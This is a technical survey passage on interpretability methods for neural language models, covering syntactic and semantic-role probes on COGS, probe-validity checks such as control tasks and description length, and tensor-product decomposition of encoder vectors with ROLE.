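To recover a tree, the researchers compute the distances for a new sentence and find its minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. These links have no direction, so the researchers train a second probe in which ‖Bh_i‖² matches each word's depth below the root. The deeper word in each linked pair depends on the other. *Burned* should have depth 0, *cake* 1, *on* 2 and *table* 3.

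On newspaper sentences, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links from the best layer of the larger BERT model. Linking each word to its neighbour gives 48.9%, and a recurrent layer with random weights gives 59.8%. Increasing k beyond 64 or 128 brought no gain, although the vectors had up to 1,024 dimensions, so the tree takes up a fairly small part of the space. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion article, interprets such a result as showing that a model encodes syntax in a form this probe can extract, which is a narrower claim than that the model has learned syntax.

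Averages over newspaper text can hide a probe's errors on particular constructions, including the one at issue here. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested sentences of the form *The mouse by the cat moves*. They used an extension of the structural probe that also predicts the direction and type of each link. The probe often linked the verb to both nouns, and incorrect parses outnumbered correct ones. It did worse when the nouns were both singular or both plural, so that the verb form fitted either.

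This resembles the burning-table error, but it does not show that the language models parse the sentences incorrectly. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the probe's training text connect neighbouring words, which could bias the probe. The models might also encode syntax imperfectly, or in a form that no linear map can recover. The problem was milder in a model that processes text in both directions, as BART's encoder does. A probe for COGS therefore needs training examples with modified subjects, because without them its mistakes could come from its own training data.

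### Two training splits

Yao and Koller trained their probes on two versions of the data. The "orig" split uses the original COGS training set, in which only objects have modifiers. The "probe" split adds a random 60% of the generalization set to the training data and another 10% to the development data. They tested both versions of each probe on the remaining 30%, about 300 sentences of each type.

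A failure on the "orig" split could mean that the encoder's vectors lack the structure or that the probe did not generalize to a construction missing from its training data. The "probe" split rules out the second explanation by including modified subjects in training. Because the encoder is frozen and cannot learn from the added sentences, a high score means that the necessary information was already in its vectors. The "orig" split is still needed to test whether a learner that has seen modifiers only on objects can find this information on subjects, as the parser's decoder must.

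As a baseline, Yao and Koller also replaced BART's vectors with random vectors of the same size.

| Sentences with every label correct (%) | Modified subjects | Nested clauses | Nested modifiers | 18 lexical types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, BART vectors, "probe" split | 82 | 91 | 92 | 100 |
| Roles, random vectors, "probe" split | 25 | 0 | 65 | 90 |
| Roles, BART vectors, "orig" split | 0 | 5 | 27 | 94 |
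| Constituents, BART vectors, "probe" split | 85 | 80 | 83 | 100 |
| Constituents, random vectors, "probe" split | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Constituents, BART vectors, "orig" split | 0 | 0 | 7 | 92 |

When the role probe's training data included modified subjects, it labelled 82% of sentences with such subjects perfectly, compared with 25% for random vectors. For the constituent probe, the figures were 85% and 1%. These results make it unlikely that BART's encoder simply discards the structure.

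However, role probes trained on random vectors still reached 65% on nested modifiers and 90% on the lexical types, so the 92% on nested modifiers is less impressive than it looks. No probe could reach these scores on pure noise, so the random vectors must still have carried some information about the words. Yao and Koller do not explain how they generated these vectors.

The vocabulary of COGS may also have helped the role probe. Yao and Koller note in an appendix that nouns such as *table* occur only after prepositions in COGS. A probe can therefore learn from the word alone that a table is never a theme, and pick the cake as the only remaining candidate without using the structure of the sentence. The low score for random vectors suggests that this clue is not enough by itself. But BART's vectors also contain information about word order and neighbouring words, and these clues together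 could account for part of the 82%.

The probed encoder also differs from the one in the failing parser. The probes used vectors from pretrained BART, but the parser's encoder was trained further on COGS, which could have changed its vectors. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, measured such changes in small language models that they fine-tuned to answer questions about roles, such as *Who took a walk?* The deeper layers changed most, while the early ones remained stable. BART's decoder uses the output of the encoder's last layer, so this finding is a reason to repeat the probing on the parser itself.

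### The case against the decoder

Yao and Koller conclude that the encoder captures all the structural information the parser needs, but the decoder cannot learn to use it for new structures. Such a gap would not be unusual. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, probed 32 models for syntax and found that the probes' accuracy did not predict how well the models distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. When this distinction depended on one particular link, such as that between subject and verb, the probe's success at finding the link matched the model's success at preferring the grammatical sentence in only 40–60% of cases.

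Further evidence against the decoder comes from tasks that don't require a logical form. Yao and Koller made two versions of COGS. In Syntax-COGS, the model must output the sentence's syntactic tree, while in POS-COGS it outputs only the part of speech of each word. They compared BART and T5 with the Neural Berkeley Parser, which is designed to build trees, and with a lookup that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data.

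| Accuracy (%) | Modified subjects | Nested clauses | Nested modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trees | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| T5, trees | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Neural Berkeley Parser, trees | 84 | 95 | 98 |
| BART, parts of speech | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| T5, parts of speech | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Most frequent tag, parts of speech | 92 | 98 | 100 |

The results for parts of speech are striking because the task hardly requires any structure. For *The baby on a tray in the house screamed*, T5 wrote two tags too many:

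```
correct:  Det N P Det N P Det N V
T5:       Det N V Det N P Det N P Det N
```

T5's answer would be correct for *The baby saw a ball in the bottle on the table*, which has the kind of structure found in the training set. A pretrained encoder is very unlikely to have represented *on* as a verb. More likely, the decoder generated a determiner and a noun and then continued with the pattern that had always followed them in training. This error is better evidence that the decoder is at fault than the probing scores are, because it comes from the trained model itself and no plausible gap in the encoder would explain it.

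Yao and Koller also tried to make the structure easier to use. Giving BART the correct tree as its input, which had not helped with modified subjects, did little for the other structural types. Accuracy rose from 0% to 5% on nested clauses and fell from 12% to 8% on nested modifiers. Overall accuracy rose by 1.5 points, mostly because of gains on the lexical types. Training BART to parse syntax as a second task raised overall accuracy by 1.0 point, while using syntax to restrict which words the encoder could attend to lowered it by 6.4 points. As before, though, the new trees differed from those in training for the encoder as much as for the decoder.

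Making the output simpler helped much more. In QA-COGS, the question-answering version of the benchmark, a copying shortcut can answer the questions about modified subjects, but scores were also higher on the other structural types. BART scored 59% on nested clauses and 69% on nested modifiers, while T5 scored 95% and 97%. Yao and Koller also built BART-QA, which replaces the word-by-word decoder with small networks that pick the answer's first and last words from the encoder's output. It scored 98% on nested clauses and 100% on nested modifiers.

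The harder part of QA-COGS complicates this picture. Its questions depend on agreement, as in these two sentences:

- *Noah ate the cakes beside a plate that was cooked.*
- *Noah ate the cakes beside a plate that were cooked.*

In one sentence the plate was cooked, and in the other the cakes were. The models trained on three of the four combinations of singular and plural and had to answer questions about the fourth. BART-QA got none of these questions right and only 6% of similar questions about verb tense, worse than ordinary BART in both cases. It reached 100% on both only when Yao and Koller restricted its choices to phrases in the correct tree. If the decoder were the only obstacle, removing it should have helped here too. The models appear to have trouble learning the right rule from incomplete data, whatever form the answer takes.

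### When subjects and objects have different codes

The probes' failure on the "orig" split suggests that the parser may fail because it lacked relevant training examples. When trained on the same data as the parser, the role probe scored 0% on modified subjects, as BART did when it generated logical forms. The 82% came from a probe trained on hundreds of such sentences. A fair comparison would need a BART parser trained on them too, and Yao and Koller do not report one. If that parser also scored highly, there would be little reason to think that the decoder had a particular weakness.

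They attribute the probe's failure on "orig" to the probe itself, which they say generalizes to new structures no better than the decoder does. But the probe may instead fail because the encoder marks nouns inside prepositional phrases differently before and after the verb. Suppose the encoder adds a vector u to the representations of these nouns when they follow the verb and a different vector v when they precede it. A simple probe can detect the mark by computing the dot product of each representation with a learned vector w, where a large positive result means the mark is present.

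In the "orig" data, prepositional phrases only follow the verb, so the probe can learn w = u. If u and v are at right angles, then w · v = 0, and the probe finds no mark on *table* in *The cake on the table burned*. The "probe" split contains both kinds of phrase. The probe can then learn w = u + v, which gives a positive result for each:

```
(u + v) · u = ‖u‖²        (u + v) · v = ‖v‖²
```

The probe would fail on one split and succeed on the other, as Yao and Koller found, even though the decoder had no special defect. The decoder would have learned to use u, and nothing in its training would have made it respond to v. Yao and Koller's probes are not linear, but the same problem can arise for any classifier trained only on u.

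The "orig" scores do not prove that the codes differ. Even if u and v were identical, a probe could learn to select the noun nearest the verb without using the mark, and so might a decoder. The encoder would then have supplied a usable code, and the failure would come from what the decoder learned from the data. This difference matters for repairing the failure, because a better decoder might learn to use a shared code but could not interpret one that never occurred in its training data.

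Work on other models partly supports the idea of different codes. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote sentences about giving in 12 constructions, such as *The man gave the woman the milk* and *It was the woman who was given the milk by the man*. They trained a linear classifier on ten constructions to judge whether two sentences assigned the same roles to the man and the woman, then tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 choices of held-out constructions. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best layer of GPT-2, it ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were held out.

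These classifiers read a single vector for the whole sentence, whereas the role probe for COGS reads one for each word, and details about individual words may be harder to recover from a single vector. Denning and colleagues got much better results from attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, with one attention head in BERT giving 79% accuracy on the held-out constructions. BERT therefore computed roles in a way that carried over to new constructions, even though the classifier could barely recover the roles from the sentence vectors. A probe that reads only an encoder's output could miss a general mechanism like this.

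Probes for grammatical errors give mixed results. *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection* (2022) tested probes for subject-verb agreement errors. Those trained on BERT's vectors worked on verbs missing from their training data, but not always on new syntactic constructions. This is similar to the split between lexical and structural generalization in COGS. However, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon usually worked on others, especially in larger models. They were still more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on, by an average of 6.6% or 14.0% depending on where in the sentence the vectors came from.

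A model could easily have a general signal that something is wrong with a sentence and still encode modifiers before and after the verb separately. Whether a sentence is grammatical is also a simpler property than which of two nouns names the thing that burned. None of these experiments moved a modifier from an object to a subject, so they make it plausible that BART encodes the two positions differently but don't show that it does.

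## Checking what a probing result shows

BART's role probe perfectly labelled 82% of sentences with modified subjects, but that success may not come from the encoder. A probe can learn the labels by itself or use the words instead of the structure. It can also recover information that the parser never uses. Researchers have developed a check for each problem, but some of the checks are disputed.

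### A probe that learns the task by itself

A probe is a trained model, and with enough parameters it can memorize which label goes with which word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with meaningless labels. A control task assigns a random label to each word in the vocabulary, and the word keeps that label in every sentence. For a probe that marks nouns inside prepositional phrases, a researcher could toss a coin for each noun. *Cake* might come up as "inside" and *table* as "outside", whatever the sentence. No rule predicts these labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Its selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

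```
selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels
```

Hewitt and Liang applied the method to the first layer of ELMo, using two tasks. The first was to predict a word's part of speech from 45 options. The second was to find the word that each word attaches to in a dependency tree. For the control version of the second task, they randomly chose whether each vocabulary word would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

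| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

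The linear probe and the large one are almost equally accurate at predicting parts of speech, but the large one can also learn random labels nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the large probe's hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help. It slightly lowered the large probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

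Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorized its labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also object to choosing probes by selectivity. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximizing selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

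The control score also depends partly on the encoder. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. It would have ranked as the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that representations cannot contain information about random labels. Each random label depends on the word, so an encoder whose vectors make words easy to identify also makes the labels easy to learn.

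Selectivity is still commonly used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as the answer to doubts about a probe's capacity and takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference is too strong for a property like being inside a prepositional phrase, because a probe might learn only that nouns for furniture usually follow prepositions. It would then score well on the real labels and badly on random ones, which lack this pattern, so its selectivity would be high even though it had found no structure in the sentence.

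### Untrained encoders and description length

Another common check replaces the trained encoder with one with random weights. The random encoder has learned no grammar, but its vectors still mix information about a word with information about its neighbours. If a probe does equally well on both encoders, its score is not evidence that the trained encoder learned anything about the property during training.

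Comparing probe accuracy on trained and untrained networks can also understate what training added. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity with the trained layer.

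Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes the effort of learning. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the encoder's vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. Their online code works in stages:

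1. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block.
4. They retrain the probe on the larger set and repeat until Bob has every label.

The description length is the total cost, where t₁ is the size of the first block and p_i is the probe after stage i:

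```
L  =  t₁ log₂ K  −  Σ_i log₂ p_i(next block of labels | their vectors)
```

Suppose that Alice has to send 1,000 labels, each "inside" or "outside" a prepositional phrase. With one encoder, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after only 100 examples. With another, it gives 0.6 after 100 examples and reaches 0.9 only after 500:

```
             labels 1–100    101–500          501–1,000
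encoder A:   100 × 1      +  400 × 0.152   +  500 × 0.152   ≈  237 bits
encoder B:   100 × 1      +  400 × 0.737   +  500 × 0.152   ≈  471 bits
```

The two probes end up equally good, but the second needs about twice as many bits because the pattern is harder to learn from its vectors.

Real and random labels differ far more in description length than in accuracy. On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe scored 97.5% on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels, with description lengths of 96 and 515 kilobits. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description length was still greater, at 302 kilobits against 173. The real labels had the shorter description length with all ten probe designs, although accuracy was higher on the random labels with eight of them.

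Voita and Titov also compared trained and untrained encoders on semantic roles. They used both the online code and a variational code, whose length directly includes the bits Alice uses to send the probe's weights.

| Vectors used to predict roles | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 81.1 | 381 | 411 |
| Untrained encoder, first layer | 84.4 | 365 | 306 |
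| Trained encoder, first layer | 91.9 | 212 | 228 |

All three measures rank the trained encoder first, but they differ on how well an untrained one does. The untrained encoder's improvement over the word vectors is 31% of the trained encoder's when measured by accuracy, 9% by the online code and 57% by the variational code. The two codes agree here on the ranking but not on the size of the gap, although Voita and Titov describe them as agreeing. Description lengths are therefore most useful for comparing encoders under the same code, and a report needs to specify the code.

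### Whether an encoder can add information

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection: an encoder cannot contain more information about a sentence's syntax than the sentence itself. Let S be a sentence, R the vectors that the encoder computes from it, and T a property such as which noun is the theme of *burned*. The mutual information between T and R measures how much uncertainty about T disappears once R is known:

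```
I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)
```

H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand, and H(T | R) is what remains. The data-processing inequality states that no computation on S can add information about T:

```
I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)
```

Pimentel and colleagues then assume that an encoder never produces the same vector twice, whether for two sentences or for two positions in one sentence. This is plausible because the vectors are long lists of real numbers. In that case someone could in principle work backwards from R to S, so the inequality also holds in the other direction:

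```
I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S),   and therefore   I(T; R) = I(T; S)
```

The vectors contain exactly as much information about the theme of *burned* as the six words do. The same is true of an untrained encoder if it also gives different inputs different vectors. On this view, researchers can learn about language from a perfect probe, but not about the encoder. It also makes no difference whether the probe "learned the task" or the vectors "encode the structure". Researchers should use the most accurate probe available, because every real probe underestimates the mutual information and a better one underestimates it less.

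The usual reply is that probing should measure how easily a probe can extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable aim but point out that nobody had defined ease of extraction rigorously, and that counting a probe's layers is not enough. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a definition based on an existing theory of usable information. They restrict the probe to a family of functions V, such as all linear classifiers, and measure the uncertainty that remains when the best member of the family makes the prediction:

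```
H_V(T | R)  =  min over f in V of the average of −log f[R](T)
I_V(R → T)  =  H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)
```

If V contains every possible function, I_V equals the mutual information and the objection applies in full. When V is a limited family of functions, an encoder can increase the usable information. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted document and its plain text have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Similarly, a model that gave every sentence a unique number would lose no information, but a simple classifier could predict little from the numbers.

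Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, on parts of speech in 11 languages. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's, because each BERT vector determines the word it stands for. But the estimates were lower for BERT in six of the languages. They attribute this to limited training data, which means that even their powerful probes measured what a learner could extract from a finite sample.

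In a semantic parser, the decoder has to extract roles after seeing modifiers only on objects. An online code could put a probe in the same position by sending the labels for modified objects first and those for modified subjects last. If the subject labels then needed few bits, what the probe learned from objects would have carried over to subjects. A large number of bits would be harder to interpret, because the representations might encode subjects differently, or the probe might have learned to pick the nearest noun.

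### Words and positions in place of structure

Because *table* occurs only after prepositions in COGS, a role probe could rule it out as a role filler from the word alone, and ordinary text offers similar shortcuts. Pimentel and colleagues found that, for English, BERT added only 0.16 bits to the information fastText gave about parts of speech, out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. For dependency labels, which rely more on the rest of the sentence, it added 0.55 out of 4.48 bits.

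Conditional probing removes the contribution of the word directly. Hewitt and colleagues train two probes, one on a context-free word vector joined to the encoder's vector, and the other on the same word vector joined to zeros:

```
added by context = score([word ; encoder's vector]) − score([word ; 0])
```

For *burned* and *table*, both probes could learn that tables are never themes, and the subtraction would cancel that advantage. In simpler comparisons, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Conditional probing corrected this by showing that only the information already available from the word itself had faded, while information that depends on context lasted into deeper layers. Agarwal and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of word identity by subtracting each word's initial vector from its later ones before they trained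 their probes.

Another check is to test the probe on words that never occur in its training data. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, where they probed sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb. The probe could not have memorized the tense of each test verb, but it still scored 82.5% on one recurrent model that started from pretrained word vectors. When the model learned its word vectors from scratch, the score fell to 61.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the information therefore came with the pretrained word vectors, in which past-tense verbs that the probe hasn't seen presumably resemble ones it has. Holding out words doesn't prevent a probe from using such similarities.

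Invented words remove more of these similarities. A researcher could keep the grammatical words and replace the rest, as in *The wug on the dax blicked*. A probe that still selects the wug as the argument of *blicked* must be using word order, endings or structure. Failure is less informative, because the encoder may process such unusual input badly. *The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), notes that language models often do worse on agreement and other syntactic tasks when the words are rare or invented.

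COGS also allows a simpler test with real words. *The table beside the cake burned* swaps the usual positions of the two nouns, so a probe that relies on vocabulary would choose the cake. Yao and Koller used the same vocabulary for both positions in the harder part of their question-answering benchmark, but they do not report a role probe trained on those sentences.

None of these tests stops a probe from using position, such as whether a noun comes right before the verb. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to this problem. Its probes classified language models' internal states by whether they succeeded when inserted into another computation. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well using position alone. To check for this, the paper shuffles the real labels among states at the same position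 and trains control probes on the result. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls. An equivalent test for COGS would compare nouns at the same distance from the verb, some inside a prepositional phrase and others outside.

### Information that a model does not use

A probe can pass all of these checks and still recover information that has no effect on the model's output. Ravichander and colleagues showed this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on equally large samples with mixed tenses. They then probed both groups for tense. For one of the recurrent models, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training.

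Pretrained word vectors explain only part of this. With word vectors learned from scratch, the scores dropped to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and about equal. Ravichander and colleagues then used artificial strings instead of language. They trained a model to compare the first letters of two strings of a's and b's, and inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Models with smaller representations were less likely to retain it.

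The opposite error is also possible, because a model can use information that a linear probe misses. Suppose that two features of a noun's vector, a and b, can each be 1 or −1, and that the noun is inside a prepositional phrase when the two are equal:

```
inside:   (1, 1)  and  (−1, −1)          outside:   (1, −1)  and  (−1, 1)
```

A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c and answers "inside" if the result is positive. The results for the two inside cases add up to 2c, and so do those for the two outside cases. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of weights works. A small network with a hidden layer, like those inside a Transformer, can easily compare a and b, though. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe with two hidden layers found 93.9% of dependency links, compared with 89.0% for the bilinear probe. The hidden-layer probe had a low selectivity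 of 1.9, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was information that the bilinear probe had missed.

If models relied on the trees that probes recover, models with better trees might be expected to make better grammatical judgements. Agarwal and colleagues, who found no such relationship overall, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoder-only, seven encoder-only and four versions of T5. They used three kinds of syntax probe:

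- Hewitt and Manning's structural probe.
- An orthogonal version, which can only rotate the vectors and rescale their dimensions.
- A head word probe, which predicts the word that each word attaches to.

The grammar test was BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs such as *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For each kind of probe, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a model's BLiMP accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the grammatical sentences.

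| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that ten more points of probe accuracy go with 1.3 more points on BLiMP. None of the slopes differed significantly from zero, and the probes explained at most about 5% of the variation between models. When Agarwal and colleagues divided BLiMP into 13 phenomena, only agreement of pronouns like *themselves* had a significant relationship with any syntax probe. Subject-verb agreement had none, although it depends directly on finding the subject.

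They also trained a control probe to recover similarities between word meanings, using pairs of words with the same part of speech. This probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, a grammatical task with no obvious connection to word meaning. A single correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model uses syntax, since better models may have vectors that are better for many purposes.

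The study does not rule out a modest relationship between probe accuracy and performance. With only 32 models, the 95% confidence interval for the structural probe's slope, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about −0.04 to 0.30. Agarwal and colleagues say they made no causal interventions and had found no correlation worth examining that way. But a model could depend on a syntactic representation even if probe accuracy did not predict performance across models. All 32 might represent syntax well enough for BLiMP and differ in how they use it. Testing whether a particular model needs the representation requires changing it.

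Graichen and colleagues found a similar mismatch across the wider literature. Their review covers 337 articles on syntax in Transformer language models. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported that they had recovered syntactic information, and the rate did not differ substantially between argument structure, agreement and parts of speech. (Argument structure is the closest of these to the roles in COGS.)

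The models' behaviour did differ, with median accuracy on BLiMP above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for argument structure. The review also analysed 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 other studies covering 113 languages, and again found agreement and parts of speech easier than average and argument structure harder. Successful probing for argument structure is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles argument structure.

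The comparison is coarse, however, because Graichen and colleagues recorded whether each study reported success, not how accurate its probes were. Smaller differences between phenomena could have been lost. Studies with positive results are also more likely to be published. The review excluded studies that focus on encoder-decoder models, which most COGS experiments use.

### The checks applied to the COGS probe

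Yao and Koller ran one of these checks, the comparison with random vectors, and their probes clearly passed it on modified subjects. They report no control task, description length, or test with held-out or invented words. Their probe had 1,024 hidden units and dropout, much like the designs that Hewitt and Liang found to be unselective. They did not alter BART's representations to see whether its logical forms changed.

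Random vectors still scored 90% on role labelling for the lexical types, so a probe can learn most of that task without a trained encoder. BART's 100% on the same sentences is therefore weak evidence that its encoder represents roles. The random vectors may have carried word order as well as word identity, since words alone don't always determine a role (Emma can be either the agent or the theme of *liked*). If so, their 25% on modified subjects would be stronger evidence for BART, because words and order together were not enough there. Constituent labelling is less open to this doubt, because random vectors scored only 16% on the lexical types.

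### What a probing report should contain

- The exact model and layer, and whether the encoder was probed before or after training on the parsing task.
- The definition of the labels, the scoring rule, and the score for always guessing the most common label.
- The probe's size and training data, including any constructions missing from that data.
- Selectivity on a control task, or description length with the type of code.
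- Scores for context-free word vectors and for an untrained encoder of the same design, with the method used to generate any random vectors.
- Results on held-out or invented words, and on nouns matched for position.
- Separate scores for each construction, with the variation between training runs.
- The result of a causal intervention, or a plain statement that the probe shows only what is decodable.

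## Decomposing representations into words and structural roles

A probe tests for one property at a time, whereas other methods try to account for the whole representation. Researchers write a formula that builds a sentence's vector from its words and their places in the structure, then measure how closely the result matches the vector the network computes. If the match is good, they can also change one word in the formula and predict what the decoder will write.

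### Multiplying words by roles

The tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990, is a formula of this kind. It treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In a sentence, the fillers are words, and the roles might be "agent" and "theme" or simply "first word" and "second word". Every filler f and every role r has its own vector. The tensor product f ⊗ r multiplies each number in one vector by each number in the other, which gives a matrix, and the representation of the structure S is the sum of these matrices:

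```
e(S)  =  Σ_k  f_k ⊗ r_k
```

Suppose that John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the agent role is (1, 0) and the theme role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences about love come out like this:

```
John loves Mary:   John ⊗ agent + Mary ⊗ theme  =  [1 0] + [0 3]  =  [1 3]

[2 0]   [0 1]     [2 1]

Mary loves John:   Mary ⊗ agent + John ⊗ theme  =  [3 0] + [0 1]  =  [3 1]

[1 0]   [0 2]     [1 2]
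```

The two sentences have different matrices even though they use the same words. Multiplying the first matrix by the agent vector (1, 0) gives John's vector, (1, 2), so anyone who knows the role vectors can recover John as the agent. If both nouns had the role (1, 0), both sentences would give the same matrix, with 4 and 3 in its first column and zeros in its second, and this matrix would be a bag of words that doesn't record who loves whom.

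The formula does not specify the roles. McCoy and others had found that recurrent networks trained on simple string manipulations produce encodings very close to tensor products, but they had to guess the roles, for example by numbering the symbols from left to right. No guess worked well for SCAN, the benchmark of commands and actions. Building on this work, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) trained a second network, called ROLE, to find the roles in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*.

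### Learning the roles

ROLE analyses a network that has already finished training. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run every command through the trained encoder and save the final vector.
2. An LSTM reads the same command. For each word, it spreads a set of weights over 50 candidate role vectors, and the weighted sum becomes that word's role vector.
3. ROLE multiplies each word vector by its role vector, adds up the products and applies a linear map W and a constant vector b, which bring the result to the size of the encoder's vector: ê = W Σ f ⊗ r + b.
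4. Training adjusts the word vectors, the role vectors, the LSTM, W and b to make ê as close as possible to the saved vector.

An added penalty pushes the LSTM to assign each word a single role and to use each role at most once per command. The penalty applies only to ROLE, and nothing pushed the original encoder towards this structure.

Soulos and colleagues studied a GRU, a type of recurrent network, that compressed each command into 100 numbers. It had no attention mechanism, so its decoder received only these numbers from the encoder. To test ROLE's approximation, ê, they gave it to the decoder in place of the real encoding and counted how often the output was still correct.

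| What determines a word's role | Decoder's output correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Learned, as a weighted mix of roles | 94.8 |
| Learned, with one role per word and the rest of the formula refitted | 92.4 |
| Learned, with one role per word and no refitting | 81.7 |
| The words on either side | 44.0 |
| Position counted from both ends | 10.7 |
| Position counted from the right | 7.0 |
| Position counted from the left | 6.7 |
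| Nothing (bag of words) | 4.5 |
| Position in a parse tree | 4.3 |

ROLE's capacity calls for caution, as it did with large probes. Its LSTM reads the whole command in both directions, so a mixed role vector could carry information about other words as well as structure. The 92.4% in the second row reduces this concern because each word there has only one role from a fixed list, but the choice of role can still depend on the rest of the command.

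ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles. By examining its choices on the training commands, Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 rules that predict the role of every word, and the rules matched ROLE exactly on 98.7% of all commands. For *jump around left after walk thrice*, they give:

```
jump:11   around:36   left:8   after:17   walk:4   thrice:46
```

Role 8 marks the last word of the command before *after*, and role 46 marks the last word of the command that follows it. These positions are useful because *twice* and *thrice* can occur only there. Role 17 occurs only in commands with *after*, and role 30 only in those with *and*. A decoder could use these two roles to tell whether to reverse the order of the actions, since *after*, unlike *and*, reverses it. Soulos and colleagues inferred this from the encodings and did not analyse how the decoder works.

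### Constituent surgery

Replacing the whole encoding shows that the formula is accurate overall. Soulos and colleagues also tested whether its individual parts have the effects it predicts, using a procedure they call constituent surgery. The command *jump opposite left* means to turn left twice and then jump, while *jump around left* means to repeat a left turn and a jump four times. The researchers edited the encoding of the first command to try to produce the output of the second.

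The obvious edit is to subtract the product for *opposite* and add the one for *around*. By the 47 rules, however, *left* has role 26 after *opposite* and role 22 after *around*, so its product has to change too:

```
new encoding  =  encoding  −  W(opposite ⊗ r2)   +  W(around ⊗ r3)
                           −  W(left ⊗ r26)      +  W(left ⊗ r22)

output before:   TL TL JUMP
output after:    TL JUMP TL JUMP TL JUMP TL JUMP
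```

(The paper's text gives only three repetitions for *around*, but SCAN's grammar requires four.) The encoder never reads *around* in this procedure, but the decoder produces the new actions because the arithmetic has put the word into the encoding.

Soulos and colleagues also made several edits in a row. Starting from *run left twice after jump opposite right thrice*, they replaced *run* with *look*, *jump* with *walk*, *left* with *right*, *twice* with *thrice* and *opposite* with *around*. The output was correct after every step. They report high accuracy even for long sequences of edits, but they only exchanged words of the same grammatical category and did not replace *and* or *after*, because those words change many other roles in the command.

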